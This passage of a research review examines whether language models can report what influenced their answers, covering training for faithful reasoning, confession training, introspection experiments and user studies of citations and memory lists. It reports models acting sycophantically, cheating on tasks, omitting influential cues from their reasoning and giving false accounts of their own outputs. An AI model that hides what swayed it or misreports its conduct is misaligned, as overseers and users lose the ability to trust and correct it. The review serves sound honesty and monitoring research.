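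A simpler explanation is that the model learned to write a certain kind of sentence in one place, and the training didn't connect that sentence to the final line. The model almost always wrote "none" there before training, and it continued to do so afterward. CREDIT, which corrects only the final line, caused the opposite mismatch. The model often drafts that line in its reasoning, and after CREDIT the final version contradicted the draft in 26% of the replies that contained one, up from 2%. In one case, a hidden tag falsely named Fidel Castro, rather than Leon Trotsky, as the leader whom Ramón Mercader assassinated. The model credited the tag in its draft but wrote "none" in the final line.

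So a developer has to decide who needs the information, because verbalization fine-tuning would help someone who monitors the reasoning for problems but not a user who reads only the answer.

### Other ways to train honest reports

Hase and Potts aim at the monitor. Their method, counterfactual simulation training, rewards reasoning that lets someone predict what the model would have done in a different situation:

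1. Software adds a cue to a question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is X.
2. The model reasons and answers with the cue, and answers again without it.
3. A second model reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts what the first model would say without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to make the cue's role clear, and the second model tries again.
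5. The first model trains on the versions that led to correct predictions and away from the ones that didn't.

After training, the second model caught 87% of influential cues in the test where it had previously caught 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Prompts that asked for honest or exhaustive reasoning helped much less.

In one example, a woman who had eaten a doughnut her husband was saving asked whether this was morally unacceptable, and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b reasoned that the offence was minor and answered no. After training, it reasoned that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, wrote that it would adjust its response to match her view, and again answered no. The model was just as sycophantic as before, but a monitor could now detect this from its reasoning.

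The method worked badly for cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. On a score that combines missed influences and false alarms, a large Qwen model improved from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. The leave assistant could therefore fail to report a web page that had led it to disregard the current policy.

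OpenAI has tried training a model to report honestly on its own conduct, separately from its answer. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking to confess, on request, when it had broken its instructions or policies. After the model answers, a system message asks for a second output, the confession. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* describes this as a structured report on how well the model followed its instructions, whether it cut corners and what it was unsure about. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that the researchers used this step in a quarter of the training.

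The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the researchers compare this arrangement to an "anonymous tip line". A model that cheated on the task keeps whatever reward it got and can earn more by admitting that it cheated. This removes one reason to lie, though the model can confess only to what it can recognise.

Another difference is that a confession reports whether the model broke a rule, while a "RELIED ON" line reports what influenced its answer. A judge can often check for a broken rule by comparing the rule with what the model did. But a judge can't tell from the reply alone whether a suggestion changed the answer, and the confession training didn't include removal tests to find out.

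### The case for reliable reports

These methods improve models' reports without showing how far the improvement could go. An argument that models could one day report the causes of their answers reliably needs three premises:

1. When information in the context changes an answer, something inside the model represents that fact.
2. The model can use this representation when it writes about its answer.
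3. Training can make the model report what the representation contains, and not just what sounds plausible.

#### Does the model represent the cause?

Researchers can predict fairly well from a model's hidden state whether it will use a hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes classifiers that Mirtaheri and Belkin trained to do this. Using the hidden state from before the model began reasoning, the classifiers did as well as a language model that read all of the reasoning. They did better with the hidden state from after the reasoning. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues trained a classifier to detect unfaithful reasoning from how ideas develop between the model's layers.

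The hidden state therefore contains information that predicts influence, but the premise requires more than that. A classifier could succeed by detecting low confidence in the answer, since a model with low confidence is more likely to follow a hint. A signal that is easy to read from the hidden state may also play no part in producing the answer, as Shih and colleagues' editing experiments suggested.

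Whether a hint influenced an answer depends on what the model would have answered without it, and in ordinary use nobody reruns the model without the hint to find out. An assistant that copies "16 weeks" from the policy may have no representation of what it would have said without the policy. It might be able to work this out by reconsidering the question, but the result would be a prediction, not a memory of what caused the answer.

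#### Can the model use that representation?

Philosophers say people have privileged access to their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know you're hungry without observing yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you tell them. If a model had this kind of access to the causes of its answers, its reports could contain information that no outside observer could get from the text.

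Felix Binder and colleagues looked for such an advantage in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, then trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model predicted the first's.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models with different training may differ in ways that make one better at the task without any introspection. In the paper's experiments, models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

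*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a test much closer to self-attribution. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint, and to what. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B got the whole prediction right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model with the same training and 8.9% for Qwen3-8B without it.

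This is good evidence that a model can have an advantage in explaining itself, but not that it looks up the cause of its answer. The trained Qwen could instead work out what it would answer without the hint, which it can do better than Llama because it knows roughly the same things as the original Qwen. The advantage may also come from being similar to the model being explained, rather than from being the same model. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, models received values from inside Llama-3.1-8B and had to describe what those values represented. Llama-3-8B, its predecessor, did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself.

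A more direct method is to change a model's internal state and test whether the model can report the change. Lindsey (2026) did this with Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first released in 2025. To represent the idea of capital letters, for instance, Lindsey subtracted the hidden state for ordinary text from the hidden state for text in capitals. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's hidden state while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

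Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the injected idea about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of about zero. In the capitals example, the model reported an injected thought before the idea had affected its writing, so it couldn't have inferred the change from its own words. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and notes that models may make up further details about the experience.

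Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on what produced an answer. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as if Claude Opus 4.1 had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the idea of bread into the model's hidden state from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. It seems to have used its earlier hidden state to answer, which is a form of special access. Its report that it intended the word was still false, because Lindsey had written it.

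Later studies disagree about how much information such reports contain. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that two large open models could detect an injection but mostly made up what it was, with "apple" the most common wrong guess for both. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model had some information about which of nine concepts had been injected. By default the model denied that anything had happened, although its hidden state contained clear signs of detection. When the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

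Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models detect only that something is odd. They added a condition in which they didn't alter the hidden state, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported an injected thought here too. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options, the models couldn't reliably tell an altered prompt from an altered hidden state. A model that can't make this distinction can hardly be relied on to say which sentence in the prompt affected it.

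#### Does training bring it out?

A model can learn to detect an influence without learning to mention it. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and recorded whether the model's answer changed. In one example, someone stays late to finish a colleague's report, and adding the word "secretly" could change the motive the model gives from being helpful to taking credit.

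When the researchers trained two small models to give a yes-or-no verdict on whether an insertion had changed their answer, the correlation between verdict and fact rose from near zero to more than 0.66. But when these models explained their answers in ordinary prose, they still tended to leave the influential words out. Cheah and colleagues then used a different reward:

reward = 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted words exactly when they changed the answer, and 0 otherwise

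With this reward, the correlation between mentioning the words and being influenced by them reached 0.664. So training can get models to disclose what they detect, at least for the kind of influence it covers. Models trained on inserted words mostly didn't learn to disclose the influence of a user's opinion, or vice versa, similar to CREDIT's partial transfer. A general ability to look up causes should transfer better, so the models may instead be learning separate rules of thumb about which kinds of text tend to sway them.

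### An outside model with the same text

If the models are using rules of thumb, another model could learn them too. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested this for reports about whether an answer came from the context or from stored knowledge. In an earlier study, Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models claims that contradicted their stored knowledge, such as the claim that the capital of France is Rome. The models could then predict, from a few examples, how strongly their own hidden states favoured the stored fact or the claim, which seemed to show introspection.

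Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that received only the two names, "France" and "Rome", and nothing from the model's later layers. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Prediction | Llama 3 70B about itself | Classifier | Gemma 3 27B about itself | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the stored fact | 46 | 50 | 48 | 57 |
| Strength of the false claim | 54 | 55 | 42 | 50 |

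The classifiers did at least as well, probably because models stick more firmly to facts about well-known subjects. The classifiers seem to have learned from many more examples than the models received, so the comparison wasn't equal. But it shows that a model could get these results without examining itself.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) makes a similar comparison for broader self-descriptions, using twelve models from six developers. The models' self-descriptions were largely generic when compared with predictions made from the outside, and more capable models showed no clear improvement.

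Zhou and colleagues checked their own results in this way. A classifier given only the question and the suggested answer scored 0.78 at predicting whether the suggestion was influential. (The score is the chance that it ranks a random influential case above a random non-influential one, so guessing gives 0.50.) Adding the trained model's own statement raised the score to 0.87. The statement therefore contained something the classifier had missed, but most of the improvement over guessing was possible without it. A better classifier might close the gap, and Zhou and colleagues claim only that the statements are accurate, not that they come from introspection.

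For many purposes, users need only accuracy. A weather forecast is useful even though the forecaster has no special access to tomorrow's weather. If a model's self-attributions are right 86% of the time, the employee can give them that much weight, however the model arrives at them.

The difference matters when the case is unlike the ones in training. Suppose the leave assistant took "16 weeks" from the web page, although the current policy gives the same figure. An outside observer would guess that the figure came from the policy, because that is the sensible source. A model that reports by guessing would also name the policy, and its wrong answer would be convincing. Only a model with access to what happened could name the web page.

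Special access wouldn't be enough either. Claude Opus 4.1 apparently consulted its own hidden state in the bread experiment and still gave a false report. Lindsey's models missed most of the injected thoughts. A report would need both access and accuracy to be trustworthy in a case like the web page, and no experiment so far has shown both for text in an ordinary context.

For a developer who can rerun the model, comparing its answers with and without a suggestion is a better test of the suggestion's influence than asking the model. Zhou and colleagues found that a single extra answer without the suggestion matched their influence labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this is optimistic because that answer was one of the four used to produce each label. The employee can leave out her own suggestion and ask again in a new chat, but she can't remove the system prompt or the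 web page, so she depends on the company to test those.

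## What people do with displayed sources

Suppose the leave assistant shows the employee a list of sources under its reply, "You get 16 weeks." The list helps her only if it changes what she does, for example by leading her to open the policy and notice the one-year condition. Researchers who study such displays measure several outcomes:

- trust, usually a rating that people give the answer or the assistant;
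- accuracy, meaning how often people accept right answers and reject wrong ones;
- the time people take;
- whether people can correct the system, for instance by deleting a false memory.

Higher trust is an improvement only if the answers deserve it. A display that made people trust every answer more would help when the assistant was right and do harm when it was wrong. The balance depends on how often the assistant is right:

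correct decisions = p × (right answers accepted) + (1 − p) × (wrong answers rejected)

Here p is the share of the assistant's answers that are right, and the other terms are also shares.

### Citations raise trust, even random ones

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while others saw citations to pages found for someone else's question.

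People trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Relevant citations raised trust more than random ones, though even random ones reportedly raised it. That increase disappeared when people checked the random citations, with an average trust score of 7.55 compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, but people who check citations may be more sceptical to begin with.

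The effect was small, as the paper's statistics imply that the number of citations explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The study didn't record whether the answers were right, so it can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. Even the relevant citations came from a search that ran after the chatbot had answered, so none influenced the answer.

Citations alone are a weak reason to trust a chatbot. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often (84.7%) but ranked third for accuracy (93.7%), while GPT-5 cited them second most often (97.8%) but ranked fifth for accuracy (85.0%). Six models are too few to rule out a link between citation rate and accuracy.

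Labels that describe an answer's sources or the model's confidence may have only a brief effect. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on 5,151 people. The labels slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but the effect vanished once they learned whether the answer was right. In separate interviews, one person took a confidence percentage to mean how closely the answer matched its source, and another thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked.

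### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured accuracy as well as confidence. They gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each one correctly. Participants also saw a reply to each question from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time, though they didn't know that. Some replies included an explanation, three links, or both.

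| Theta's reply | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 21.8 | 4.92 |
| With explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 | 5.47 |
| With links | 73.4 | 31.8 | 5.43 |
| With both | 79.9 | 23.1 | 5.61 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Links helped with both right and wrong answers, although people spent longer on each question. But even with links, people accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers, and they were more confident than people who saw no links.

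When Theta was wrong and participants clicked a link, they rejected its answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may arise because careful people click more. The links also led to real, mostly accurate pages. Citations in actual products often fail to support the answer, so they would probably help less.

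By the formula above, links alone lead to more correct decisions than links with an explanation only if the assistant is right less than about 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, people shown links with an explanation would decide correctly 74% of the time, while someone who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because people would probably reject fewer correct answers from a more reliable assistant. But they show that a display can do harm by making people reject correct answers.

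### Passages, explanations and highlighting

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages picked by search software, and a third had an AI-written explanation. The rates below for right and wrong answers are approximations calculated from the paper's overall figures.

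| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions (%) | 85.7 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| Right answers accepted (%) | 91 | 84 | 98 |
| Wrong answers rejected (%) | 74 | 81 | 40 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The groups made similar numbers of correct decisions overall, but the people with explanations trusted the AI most and missed most of its errors. This result may overstate the danger of explanations in general, because the researchers told the model to justify each answer but told participants that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct.

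People took less time with the three passages than with the full article, and missed no more errors. The passages worked less well than the full article for answers that drew on several parts of it, although that difference could be due to chance. The researchers excluded responses from people who seemed not to have opened the material, so the results describe people who look at what they are given.

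Highlighting can direct people to the parts of an answer that need checking. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026), 12 people answered quiz questions using AI-written replies about a fictional company, and could open the company's documents to check. They got 78.1% right with no highlighting, 84.4% when software highlighted doubtful sentences, and 87.5% when one colour marked contradictions and another marked statements missing from the documents.

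Adding short explanations left the score at 86.9%, but participants tended to rank the displays with more information as more useful. They opened the documents less often with explanations, 9 times per 20 replies instead of 12, though the evidence for this difference is weak.

Highlighting has to be accurate to help. The software in this study labelled 96.5% of sentences correctly. In a later test that included some deliberately wrong labels, participants scored 78.6% on replies with those labels and 90.0% on the others. The replies and questions differed, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

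### How often people open sources

People rarely open sources in everyday use. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of web browsing by 900 US adults. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked ChatGPT use on US desktop computers for ten months. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The table compares the three studies' results with those of the experiments above.

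| Setting | Action | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews, everyday use | Clicked a cited source | About 1% of visits |
| ChatGPT, everyday use | Visited an outside site | 5.4% of sessions |
| Ding and colleagues' experiment | Hovered over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Students judging ChatGPT's answers | Clicked a reference | About 12% |
| Kim and colleagues' online experiment | Clicked a link | 25.8% of answers with links |
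| Kim and colleagues' video sessions | Checked a source | 63.8% of tasks with sources |

The figures for everyday use are probably somewhat low. Chapekis and colleagues counted clicks only on the first three sources, and collected the overviews in April for searches people made in March. Many ChatGPT sessions involve no web search, so there may be no sources to open. Still, 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to an outside site in ten months.

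People check more when checking is their task or someone is watching. Participants in *Is That Clear?* (2026), who had to evaluate AI responses, opened between 1.1 and 1.6 sources per response on average. But being asked to check isn't always enough. Ouyang and Narechania's students clicked on references even less with the other eight chatbots than with ChatGPT, and mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.

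People can reasonably leave a source unopened when little depends on the answer. But much of the benefit in these experiments came from people reading the material. If only one visitor in a hundred opens a source, adding a list of sources will probably improve decisions much less than the experiments suggest.

### Influence scores and lists of memories

There is very little evidence on whether influence scores help people. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested a tool that displays these scores as a heatmap, a grid whose colours show how much each input token affected each output token. An AI-written explanation accompanies the heatmap. The 18 participants were computer science students who also used two other displays of a model's workings.

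The study measured understanding with three multiple-choice questions about each of the three displays. Average scores ranged from 95% for novices to 100% for experts, but the paper doesn't give a separate score for the heatmap. No comparison group worked without the tool, so the high scores may mean the questions were easy. Participants gave the heatmap the lowest median rating for ease of use, 3 out of 5, and found it confusing.

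About one in nine statements in the heatmap explanations also failed an automatic check. The study didn't test whether people who understood a heatmap could use it to spot a wrong answer.

There seems to be no controlled study of whether seeing a list of an assistant's memories improves people's decisions. Such a list may be incomplete, as Jarin and colleagues found in tests of the products. Asking the assistant doesn't fully solve this. When they asked about specific details, it revealed, on average, another 19% of the details beyond what a general request for its memories brought up.

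The other obstacle is that people may be unable to correct what they find. *HEAMS* (2026) tested six memory systems for AI agents and found that requests to delete or edit memories usually fail. It recommends letting people change individual memories directly instead of asking the agent to do it. A working delete button would help the employee more than a detailed list she can't change.

### What users and developers need

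A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs a few passages she can check. For the employee, one paragraph of the current policy would be enough if it included the one-year condition and the date. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) describes a display that presents evidence one piece at a time, most useful first, so the reader can stop when she has enough to decide.

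A developer who wants to know why the assistant said "12 weeks" needs the full text that reached the model, including the old policy, the hidden instructions and any summary. They then have to run the model repeatedly with parts of that text removed. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) uses diagnostic tests to trace wrong answers to their causes. Human reviewers agreed closely with its automatic verdicts on 94 errors.

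Neither display would work well for the other person. The user's list may omit a page that the system read but didn't cite, and that page could have caused the error. The developer's record could run to thousands of tokens, and the employee would have to find the relevant paragraph herself. ELIA's users were often overwhelmed when a display showed too much at once.

Users may also mistake a list of pages that support an answer for a record of the sources the model used. In Kim and colleagues' video sessions, 9 of 16 participants treated ChatGPT's replies as at least partly explaining how it had reached its answers. One said that a citation implied the information "came from this source". A heading such as "Pages that support this answer" might prevent this misunderstanding better than "Sources" does, but someone would need to test it.

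### Is a partial list better than none?

Even a partial list of sources can help, because one good passage can be enough to expose a mistake. But people may assume the list is complete. No study seems to have tested this directly by comparing no list, a partial list and a full one, and asking people what they thought was missing.

Kim and colleagues showed participants three links picked at random from the five to ten that a search tool returned. The links helped people reject wrong answers, so a partial list of sources can be better than none. But the researchers didn't ask whether participants thought there were other sources.

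In Irons and colleagues' study, people who saw three passages from an article rejected more of the right answers than people who saw the full article. Those who saw only the passages may have taken a fact's absence as a sign that it was false, even though the instructions described the passages as only a few paragraphs from the article. They may also just have been cautious.

Whether a partial list helps depends on what the user wants to find out. A list with only the current policy is enough if the employee wants to check the 16 weeks. But she can't use it to find out whether the assistant used the memory of her pregnancy. For that purpose it may be worse than no list, because she could conclude from the omission that the assistant hadn't used the memory.

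A warning might reduce this risk, especially if it names what is missing. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), 21 people compared pairs of answers, one better than the other, before and after seeing truthful notes about them. Some notes said that an answer had no traceable source, and others named a topic it had left out. People judged the better answer more trustworthy in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them.

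The notes made it fairly obvious which answer was weaker. They described gaps in the answers rather than in a list of sources, and they were more specific than OpenAI's general warning that ChatGPT's list may be incomplete. For the employee, "This list does not include saved memories" would be a clearer warning, because she would then know that she can't use the list to answer her question about the pregnancy.
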